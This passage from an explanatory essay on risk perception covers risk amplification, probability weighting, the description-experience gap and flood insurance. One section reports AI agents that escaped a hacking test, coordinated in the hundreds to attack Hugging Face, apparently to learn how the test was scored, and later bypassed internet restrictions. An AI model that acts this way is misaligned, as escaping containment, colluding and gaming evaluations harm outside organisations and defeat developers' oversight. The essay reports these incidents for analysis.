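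Experiments can follow a message more closely. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) had people pass information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, from one person to the next. The details gradually disappeared, but perceptions of the risk spread along the chain and grew stronger. Jagiello and Hills (2018) note that many studies suggest such processes could rapidly change attitudes and behavior across populations.

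This research is relevant to social media, where anyone who receives a warning can become a station and pass it on. But a chain is a poor model of a social network, because users can often look up the original message, see others dispute it, or ignore it, and one user can reach thousands of people at once. The chain experiments show that retelling can amplify a perceived risk, but they don't show whether social media do so overall.

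The framework's most serious weakness is that calling a response "amplified" seems to imply that there is a correct level of response. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is any "true" risk that society distorts. Yet they write that attenuation can lead people to underestimate a risk and respond too weakly, which makes sense only if some other estimate or response would have been better. Researchers often use expert estimates or direct harm as the baseline, but expert estimates can be wrong, and direct harm leaves out what an event reveals about future risks.

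Some hazards have at least a numerical benchmark. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA's later estimate was one in 250,000, about 60 times lower. Some scientists still defended the original alarm, while a United Nations panel found no danger to people. If the EPA's figure is roughly right, parents who believed the first estimate greatly overestimated the risk.

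Without a benchmark, the framework is hard to falsify. A researcher can describe an outcry after an accident as amplification, a muted response as attenuation, and a mixed response as both. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, a study of 20 years of American risk news, Bryce (2025) notes that researchers have long complained about the lack of clear criteria for when amplification has occurred. Bryce also cites recent work in which widespread coverage amplified a risk without a single triggering event, and in which amplification and attenuation occurred together. Allowing for these cases makes the framework more realistic but leaves fewer outcomes that would count against it.

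Kasperson and colleagues did not claim to have a finished theory, and they left open whether such a theory could ever predict public reactions. But the concept of signal value does lead to a testable prediction. Among accidents with similar direct harm, those in unfamiliar systems should have larger secondary effects. A fair test would require researchers to rate each system's familiarity before they knew how the public reacted.

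### The Hugging Face intrusion

A recent case raises the same problem of what to compare a response with. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

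According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed that its models breached three organizations during faulty tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic said it then halted its external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

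Not every later event was a ripple effect of the intrusion. Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide investigation at the end of September. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI had another reason for caution in August, because it could not rule out that its next model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's own scale.

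As with Three Mile Island, the direct harm is a poor measure of what people learned from the incident. Two developers' pauses and a Senate inquiry look like a large response to a break-in at one company, but the agents had escaped the limits of a test, and hundreds of them had worked together against an outside company. A second developer had also found breaches of its own. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but it also means that an ordinary test was enough to prompt a real attack. Anyone who had been confident that developers could contain their agents had good reason to become less confident. People who already expected such failures learned less, and neither group could tell from the incident alone how likely a catastrophe was.

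Later events make it harder to argue that the first pauses were excessive. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on September 20, after OpenAI had resumed training, another of its agents got around restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer rather than to this one in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). The company also shelved the October release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

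The financial effects so far do not resemble those of Three Mile Island. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI was seeking new money at a far higher valuation than the $852 billion it had in March. The pauses were a reasonable response to evidence that containment had failed. Whether they were too long or too short depends on how likely a more harmful escape was, which neither the intrusion nor the reaction to it shows.

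## Rare events in choice, described and experienced

How much weight people give a rare event when they choose often depends on how they learned about it. In many experiments, people who read the odds gave the event too much weight. People who learned the odds by trial and error often chose as if the event were rarer than it was.

### Prospect theory's weighting function

The claim that people overweight unlikely outcomes comes mainly from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. In older theories, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, she multiplies it by a decision weight, which is higher than the probability for unlikely outcomes and lower for likely ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight:

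w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, and g measures how far the person's weights depart from the probabilities, with the two being equal when g is 1. The median participant had a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent. The table gives other values for losses.

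| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The estimates came from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student found a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4. But a 1 percent chance of losing $200 was only as bad as losing $3, close to the expected loss of $2. The theory predicts about $10 for the first gamble and $5 for the second when it uses the group's median estimates.

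The formula is least reliable for very unlikely events. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, which excludes even the 1 percent figure. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 1 in 14,000, more than 70 times the actual probability. But their experiment included no gambles with probabilities below 1 percent, and they warned that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The formula is therefore poor evidence that people overweight one-in-a-million catastrophes.

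### Learning the odds by sampling

The students in that experiment read the exact odds of every gamble, as participants in such research almost always did. People rarely know the odds when they cross a busy street or put off backing up a computer, so they have to rely on what has happened to them before.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two ways of learning about a risk. They gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices from a set of six problems. Half the students read the odds and chose. The other half saw two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each click showed a random outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked at no cost. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

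Each group had 25 students per problem. The table gives the share of each group that chose the gamble in the first column over the alternative in the second.

| Gamble | Alternative | Rare event | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
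| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The 10 percent chance of losing 32 points most resembles a hazard. About a third of the students who read the odds took that gamble, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who sampled. Where the rare event was a big win, sampling made the gamble less popular. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than the students who read the odds did. Psychologists call this pattern the description-experience gap. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the second row was too small to rule out chance.

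### Why sampling makes people neglect rare events

The students made a median of 15 draws, about seven from each button, and a rare event often fails to appear in so few draws. If an event has a 1 percent chance on each draw, the chance of missing it in 20 draws is 0.99^20, or 82 percent. Of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, about 818 never see the event, 165 see it once and 17 see it more than once. Those who see it once have seen it in 5 percent of their draws, five times the true rate. The average observed rate across all 1,000 people is still 1 percent, but most have seen nothing to worry about and a minority have seen enough to worry too much.

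Hertwig and colleagues found this effect in their data. Across the six problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 chose the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13.

Recent draws also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. The second half of each student's draws predicted 75 percent of the final choices, and the first half only 59 percent. A person who relies mostly on recent experience will tend to neglect rare events even after a long series of draws, because a rare event is unlikely to have happened lately.

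Later evidence complicates the recency explanation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined the raw data from dozens of sampling experiments with data on described gambles, more than 70,000 choices in all. Late draws predicted choices better than early draws only when people decided for themselves when to stop. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late draws predicted choices equally well. If people were forgetting early draws, late draws should have predicted choices better in both cases. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people may stop when a few draws in a row lead them to a decision, in which case the last draws would match the final choice even if people gave all their draws equal weight.

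According to Barron and Ursino (2013), Fox and Hadar suggested that unrepresentative samples might explain the whole gap. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events for other reasons as well. To test whether any gap remains without sampling error, Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. Those people still chose differently from people who had read the odds, and the difference was in the usual direction in five of the six problems with enough data.

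However, the remaining gap could arise because people overweight rare events they read about, even if they give the right weight to those they experience. Studies disagree about how much weight people give to the frequencies they have seen. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people underweighted rare events and 14 that they overweighted them. Participants might not be using probabilities at all. Someone who averages the payoffs from each button and picks the higher average would give the right weight to every outcome she had seen, and none to those she had not. In experiments of this kind, people seem to neglect rare events largely because they have not seen them often enough.

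### How large the gap is

The gap in the 2004 study was unusually large. Across the experiments that Wulff and colleagues combined, it averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and about 7.5 when both options were gambles. One reason may be that both gambles can contain rare events, whose effects partly cancel out. A gap of 20 points means that if 40 percent of people who read the odds took a gamble, about 60 percent of those who sampled would. That is substantial, but many people would choose the same option either way.

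More recent research has also found a modest gap. In an experiment reported in the supplement to *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, 48 percent of choices based on stated odds were consistent with overweighting rare events, compared with 43 percent of choices based on sampling.

These experiments differ greatly from real disasters. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare, and the largest loss in their study cost a student 64 cents. In the meta-analysis, the gap grew as outcomes became rarer in choices between a gamble and a sure amount. This gives some reason to expect a larger gap for rarer events, but the trend comes from events far more common than most catastrophes.

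### Overestimating and underweighting the same event

People who behave as if a rare event hardly matters do not necessarily think it is unlikely. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam (2009) tested this by asking the same people for both choices and probability estimates. In their first experiment, 24 Technion students chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always deducted 3 points. The other deducted 20 points with a probability of 15 percent and otherwise nothing, so the average loss was 3 points for both. After every choice, the students saw the results of both buttons. From round 51, they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next.

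Their average estimate was 27 percent, although the loss had come up in about 16 percent of the rounds they had seen. Someone who believed the estimate would expect to lose 5.4 points a round by pressing the risky button and would avoid it. Yet the students pressed it 80 percent of the time. Barron and Yechiam found that 15 of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if they underweighted it.

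These students all saw the same 15 losses in 100 rounds, so they had not simply missed the rare event. A taste for gambling does not explain the result either. In another experiment, 20 students could take 2.7 points for certain or a 15 percent chance of winning 18. On average, they estimated the chance of winning at 21 percent, which would make the gamble worth about 3.8 points, but they took it only 23 percent of the time. All 20 overestimated the chance of winning but chose as if they underweighted it.

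Barron and Yechiam think that estimates and choices come from separate processes. Rare events are memorable, and random errors in an estimate close to zero tend to push it upward. But when people choose repeatedly, they seem to rely on a few past rounds, most of which do not include the rare event. The two processes are not fully independent, since students who gave the loss a higher probability tended to choose the risky button less often. Still, their estimates influenced their choices less than prospect theory would predict.

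A recent event can move estimates and choices in opposite directions. Right after the 20-point loss came up, students in the first experiment were less willing to press the risky button but also thought another loss less likely. Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they asked 85 Israeli students about a recent period of suicide bombings. One group rated on a five-point scale how cautious they had been, averaging 3.56 for the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The other group rated the chance of a new attack, averaging 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. In fact, attacks were almost twice as common on the day after another attack, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. These students were describing their past behavior from memory, so this evidence is weaker than the button-pressing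 results.

Barron and Yechiam's experiments help to reconcile two sets of findings. Students overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism, while students who sampled gambles chose as if rare losses hardly mattered. The first finding is about how common people think an event is, and the second is about how much weight they give it when they choose, so both can be true of the same person. A homeowner might overestimate how common house fires are and still leave a dead battery in the smoke alarm because the alarm has never been needed. A survey in which people overestimate a danger therefore does not show that they are doing too much about it.

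### Hazards known only from warnings

Outside the laboratory, whether people give a hazard too much or too little weight may depend on how they learned of it. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, distinguish people who have only descriptions of a risk, only experience of it, both, or neither. Their main example is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure caused by fever. A parent who reads this figure may give it too much weight. A doctor who relies on experience may give the risk too little, because at the lower rate she would have to vaccinate 23,024 children to have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one such seizure.

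A person who knows a hazard only from warnings is in much the same position as the parent, so these experiments suggest that she will give it too much weight. But the effect on her decision depends on what else she has read. If the parent also learns that measles kills between 9 and 28 of every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to it, she may overweight that risk too, and the two errors might largely cancel out in her decision.

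Warnings also differ from laboratory gambles, in which the odds are exact and participants have little reason to doubt them. A reader who distrusts a warning may lower the stated probability before weighting it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent and a skeptical reader puts it at 1 percent. Even if she then weights that 1 percent as if it were 4 percent, she will respond less strongly than the forecast would justify. Whether she overreacts depends on which probability is right, and we can't determine that from her choices alone.

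Some warnings state no probability because nobody has the evidence to calculate one. Hertwig and Wulff think researchers in Wuhan may have been in this position when they saw the first reports of a new infectious disease. They accept that research on the description-experience gap offers no guidance in such cases. We therefore can't assume that people overweight a new hazard just because they have never experienced it.

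### When warnings compete with uneventful experience

People who live with a hazard for years have often been warned about it, but their experience is usually that nothing happened. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often seems to influence people more than warnings do. They cite a 2008 study by Barron, Leider and Stack, in which a warning had more influence when people received it before their first decision than after a series of safe outcomes. They also cite an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose when they know the odds. Most disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices and saw the results, even when they still had a complete description of the gambles.

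As a possible real-life example, Hertwig and Wulff point to the nearly 800,000 people who live in the area most at risk from Mount Vesuvius in Italy. Volcanologists have given dire warnings, and residents have been offered money to leave, but the volcano last erupted in 1944, and most residents have never seen an eruption. Living there for years without one may well have made the warnings less persuasive. But people also stay for jobs, family and homes, so staying does not show that they underweight the risk.

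Years without a disaster are evidence against a warning, but the strength of that evidence depends on the stated probability. Suppose a town is warned of a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, and a resident thinks it equally likely that the warning is right and that the town faces no danger at all. Even if the warning is right, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 years will pass without a disaster. Twenty such years should therefore lower her confidence in the warning only from 50 to about 45 percent, which is too little to justify dismissing it. If the stated chance had been 20 percent a year, the same 20 years should lower her confidence to about 1 percent, and she could reasonably dismiss the warning.

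When the rare event does happen, experience can have the opposite effect. Hertwig and Wulff cite research showing that people who lived through severe economic shocks, such as the Great Depression, later take fewer financial risks. They also describe a study in which drivers were much less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision. Hertwig and Wulff expect the drivers to return to their old habits as they make more safe trips and the memory of the crash loses its influence.

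## Insurance and preparation for rare disasters

Insurance records show that many people in dangerous places don't insure their homes against rare disasters. Economists expect most people to buy such insurance when the yearly premium is close to the expected loss, because a ruinous loss hurts so much more than a small premium.

### Homeowners in flood and earthquake areas

The US government set up a subsidized flood insurance program in 1968, but few people bought policies. The economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed homeowners to learn why and published the results in 1978. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, describes their interviews with 2,055 homeowners in 43 flood-prone areas and 1,008 in 18 earthquake-prone areas of California. About half of those interviewed had insurance, a much higher share than in the population. Fewer than 3 percent of California homeowners, for example,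 had earthquake coverage at the time.

Most of the uninsured knew that such insurance existed, but most did not know that they could buy it. Few knew the price accurately, and many overestimated it. Subsidized flood insurance cost about $3 a year for each $1,000 of coverage, and earthquake insurance for a wood-frame house cost about $2. Apparently most of the uninsured had never asked an insurance agent.

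Respondents' beliefs about the danger poorly predicted whether they bought insurance. Some who put the chance of a disaster as high as 1 in 10 had no insurance, while some who put it at 1 in 100,000 had bought a policy. Kunreuther concluded that some respondents did not understand probability. In the flood areas, 15 percent could not give any estimate.

Insurance was more common among people who had already suffered a disaster or who knew someone with a policy. One man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement in 1971, decided he could tolerate that much, and bought insurance only after a much worse flood the following year. A man being interviewed in San Francisco learned that the friend beside him had owned earthquake insurance for years, and said he would have to look into it himself. Friends tend to have similar houses and incomes, so the survey cannot show how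 much difference such conversations make.

### Insuring against blue balls

The Oregon psychologists tested insurance decisions in the laboratory as part of the same project. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reported that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

In one experiment, people imagined drawing from six urns that each held 1,000 balls. They lost points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance. The first urn had one blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points, and the last had 250, with a loss of 4 points each. For every urn, the expected loss and the premium were both 1 point. Anyone who especially wanted to avoid large losses should have insured against the single blue ball first.

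But participants risked only points, and losing 1,000 points doesn't ruin anyone the way losing a house can. The instructions told them to finish with as few negative points as possible. Someone who skips insurance on the first urn has a 99.9 percent chance of losing nothing, compared with 75 percent on the last, so it is reasonable to insure the last urn first. The researchers also ran a more realistic five-hour game, described in Kunreuther and Slovic's *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (1977). People ran a farm, chose crops, fertilizers and insurance, and received pay that depended on their earnings. Kunreuther and Slovic report that the preference for insuring against likely small losses was consistent across the experiments.

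Later researchers found the pattern less consistent. In *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000), Theil gave 118 students in Vienna almost the same six choices, but with sums of money instead of points and losses per thousand instead of colored balls. The premium again equaled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 game, in points | Loss in Theil's version, in money | Share of Theil's students who chose insurance |
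|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil's students had the opposite preference, and they kept it when he made the insurance more expensive or cheaper. He concluded that the 1977 result was an artifact of its unusual format. To identify the cause, he compared groups from three studies that also differed in country, language and instructions, so he could not be sure the format was responsible. His results still show that the original preference is not general.

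Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008), in *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses*, also found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same. They inferred that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the cause must be something other than the low probability.

### Risks below the threshold

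The 1977 study offered two explanations for its results. One was that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before. If the pain of a loss equals its square root, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points has an expected pain of 0.03, and a 1 in 4 chance of losing 4 points has an expected pain of 0.5. Losing 1 point to the premium has a pain of 1, so neither policy is worth buying, but insurance against the large loss is a much worse bargain.

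The other, more influential explanation was that people treat a risk as zero if they think its probability is below some threshold. In Kunreuther's version, a person who thinks a flood is less likely than her threshold does not consider the damage or the price of insurance. Above the threshold, she weighs the costs and benefits as an economist would expect. If her threshold is 1 in 100 and she puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 200, she will not buy insurance even with a very generous subsidy. This would help explain why so few people bought cheap flood insurance.

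Ignoring small risks can be sensible, since people have what Kunreuther and Slovic call a "finite reservoir of concern". But people who ignore every risk below a certain probability also ignore unlikely events that would be ruinous, which are the events insurance is most useful for.

A threshold would also limit how far prospect theory applies to disasters. The theory's usual formula implies that the ratio of decision weight to probability keeps growing as an event becomes less likely. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that people would therefore fully insure against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at a bad price. The evidence contradicts this, so the paper argues that a realistic theory must account for people both overweighting low probabilities and ignoring extremely low ones.

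No single threshold fits Kunreuther's survey, in which some people ignored a 1 in 10 chance and others insured against a 1 in 100,000 chance. Thresholds could differ from person to person, but then almost any purchase would fit the theory unless researchers measured the thresholds separately.

### Flood insurance after a flood

If people neglect floods because floods seldom come to mind, we would expect them to buy more insurance after a flood and let it lapse later. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this using records of American flood insurance policies and of floods that led the president to declare a disaster. From 1990 to 2007, such floods hit 92 percent of the counties he studied.

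In communities that flooded, the number of flood insurance policies per person was 8 percent higher in the year of the flood than in the year before, and 9 percent higher a year later. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These percentages are relative to the number of existing policies, so in a town where 200 of 1,000 households had insurance, a 9 percent rise would mean 18 more policies. Most of the uninsured therefore did not buy a policy even after a major flood.

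The price of insurance does not explain this pattern, because the government sets rates nationally and does not raise them for a house that floods. People also did not buy more insurance after costlier floods than after less costly ones, which suggests that they were not revising their estimates of flood damage.

Nearby communities that had not flooded but received the same local television stations increased their flood insurance coverage by about a third as much as flooded communities did. They responded equally whether or not their own flood history resembled that of the flooded community. Pachur found little sign that news reports distort estimates of how often people die from familiar causes, but Gallagher's result suggests that news can still change what people do.

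One flood should have a modest but lasting effect on someone who knows the local history. Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and one of them then has a sixth. If neither floods again in the next nine years, a resident who relied on the whole record would still think floods a fifth more likely in the town that had six. In Gallagher's simulations, people who used 50 years of flood records did not produce the rise and fall he observed. People seem to give floods too much weight when they are recent and too little after a long quiet period.

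Insurance coverage can also fall without anyone forgetting the flood, because insured residents move away and newcomers never saw it. Coverage fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which fits this explanation. But if people only counted floods since their arrival, the initial rise in coverage should have been larger in counties with many newcomers, and it was not. Gallagher could not follow individual policies, so he could not separate the effects of forgetting and migration.

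Some of the new customers may have bought flood insurance because the government requires it of people who take certain disaster loans. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, examines whether purchases after hurricanes reflect learning or policies like this one. The loan requirement would not readily explain the rise in places whose only link to the disaster victims was a shared television station.

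Most people can remain uninsured even after a series of floods. The US National Flood Insurance Program grew from 2 million policies in 1980 to about 5.5 million in 2007. But when Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, only 17 percent of the residents it affected most had flood insurance, according to a government estimate cited in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020).

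### People who pay too much

Many people also buy more insurance than they seem to need. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, cite the popularity of low deductibles. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. A homeowner might pay an extra $100 a year to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500. If she makes a claim once in 20 years, she pays $2,000 to save $500. She could easily have afforded the $500, yet she may have no insurance against a flood that would bankrupt her.

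Slovic and colleagues thought that insuring against small, frequent losses rather than rare disasters made sense to people who regard insurance as an investment. A policy against frequent losses pays out often enough to seem worthwhile, while disaster insurance seems like wasted money in any year without a disaster. But people may also choose low deductibles because they dislike unexpected bills or overestimate how often they will make a claim.

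People can overpay for protection against unlikely losses too. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities from 1 to 90 percent, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, bids split into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above 4 cents. The split reappeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds.

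*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar split with much larger sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was uncertain, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those who would pay offered more. People's offers also depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

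Averaging the bids would hide this disagreement. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids twice the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss, even though nobody bid that amount. In a town divided this way, a survey could find little interest in flood insurance while a reporter could find many residents terrified of floods. The claims that people neglect rare disasters and that they overreact to them can therefore both be true of the same hazard. The laboratory bids do not show whether a particular person will neglect an unfamiliar hazard or overreact to it.

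### Cost, federal aid and distrust

Going without insurance is not necessarily a mistake. Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more for flood insurance than it is expected to pay out. At that price, a family with little money, or one with enough savings to rebuild, could reasonably decline coverage.

Price affects whether people buy insurance. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, a higher premium reduced the share who bought it by about 10 percentage points. But price cannot fully explain the low demand for flood insurance in the 1970s, when the government heavily subsidized it. Many of the uninsured had overestimated the price, so some may have made a reasonable decision based on a wrong figure. Others seem to have refused without knowing the price. One flood victim recalled that people had thought of other uses for the $60 premium, but after two floods would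 have paid $600.

Kunreuther's survey is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people skip insurance because they expect the government to rescue them. Most uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid, even those who foresaw large losses. They knew that the government helped disaster victims but had little idea of the terms. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they were counting on other taxpayers, but Kunreuther thought most had never considered how they would recover. Aid has become better known since the 1970s, so expectations may have changed.

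Distrust of insurers is harder to rule out. Someone who expects an insurer to dispute her claim has good reason to pay less for a policy, and she could become more trusting after seeing insurers pay her neighbors for flood damage. Some of the rise in coverage that Gallagher observed could therefore reflect growing trust in insurers. Distrust is a less likely reason for the zero bids in the laboratory, where the experimenters' insurance fully covered a simple, fixed loss.

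### Thirty years instead of one

If people ignore risks below a threshold, describing a risk over a longer period might raise it above the threshold. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether showing people the risk over a longer period changes their choices. In each of 15 rounds, participants either paid a small premium or took a 1 percent chance of a loss 100 times as large. In the first version, the premium was 45 cents and the loss was $45. Some participants saw the 1 percent figure and others saw the 26 percent figure. One participant in 100 played for real money. The table gives the estimated share who chose insurance in the first round.

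| Version | Participants | Told 1% | Told 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with money carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, with participants from flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |

The longer view increased purchases by 6 to 15 percentage points, with the smallest effect on people who live with the danger. The effect generally lasted as people made more choices and saw no losses, which is encouraging because experience often undermines written warnings.

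Most participants bought insurance even when they saw only the 1 percent figure. A threshold that makes people ignore every 1 percent risk therefore cannot be common, at least when an experimenter presents the danger and the insurance together. Homeowners have to notice the danger, find an agent and learn the price themselves, which may explain more of the low demand for insurance than the low probability of disaster does.

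The people who changed their minds also may not have made a better decision. Thirty rounds of insurance would cost $13.50, the same as the expected loss over those rounds, so considering the longer period doesn't change the value of the insurance. But participants saw the risk for 30 rounds beside the price for one, and some may have compared the two directly. A fairer description would give both the risk and the price for 30 years.

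Describing risks over longer periods may also change behavior outside insurance. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1982 study suggesting that television and radio messages about the lifetime risk of driving can increase seat belt use. They also found that wording can affect people's choices when the time frame stays the same. In one experiment, 40 percent of students said they would take a vaccine that protected half of its recipients against a disease expected to infect 20 percent of the population. When the vaccine was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57 percent said they would take it. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20 to 10 percent.

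### Public money before and after disasters

Governments can also spend more readily after a disaster than before one. Kunreuther reports that the US Small Business Administration approved $1.2 billion in loans to disaster victims after Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, almost four times what it had approved for all disasters from 1954 to 1965. More than $540 million of this did not have to be repaid. After Hurricane Harvey, the federal government paid over $1.2 billion in housing assistance.

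Kunreuther thought the government was generous after disasters because so few people had protected themselves. Once thousands of families have lost their homes, officials are under great pressure to help, even if they had planned to make homeowners responsible for their own losses. Taxpayers then pay for the aid, although they had no say in where the victims chose to live.

Large relief payments do not prove that a government prepared too little, because even a well-prepared government cannot prevent every flood at a reasonable cost and would still help the victims of a severe one. American governments also spent heavily on protection in advance. Gallagher cites research showing that the capacity of the country's reservoirs grew fastest between the late 1950s and the late 1970s and has grown little since 1980.

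How communities respond to a danger they could still reduce is a better sign of neglect. The flood insurance program encourages communities to manage their flood plains better, but Gallagher reports that very few take part. He found no evidence that participating communities do more after a recent flood, although residents' interest in insurance briefly increases.

Spending on pandemics is hard to interpret for the same reason. The enormous sums governments spent once COVID-19 was spreading do not show that they had neglected preparation, because even a government that had prepared sensibly would have needed to spend more in an emergency. Showing neglect would require comparing what governments spent in quiet years, before COVID-19 and since, with the losses that further preparation could have prevented. That comparison depends on how likely a severe pandemic is, and a few quiet years provide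 little evidence about that.

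## Catastrophes without precedent

Homeowners on a flood plain can learn from past floods that hit them or their neighbors, but nobody can learn this way about a worldwide catastrophe that has never happened. Some biases could lead people to neglect such a catastrophe, while others could make it seem more likely than it is.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks neglect is the main problem. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), he argues that people and governments mishandle rare catastrophes because such events do not come readily to mind, numb people instead of alarming them, and are hard to deter.

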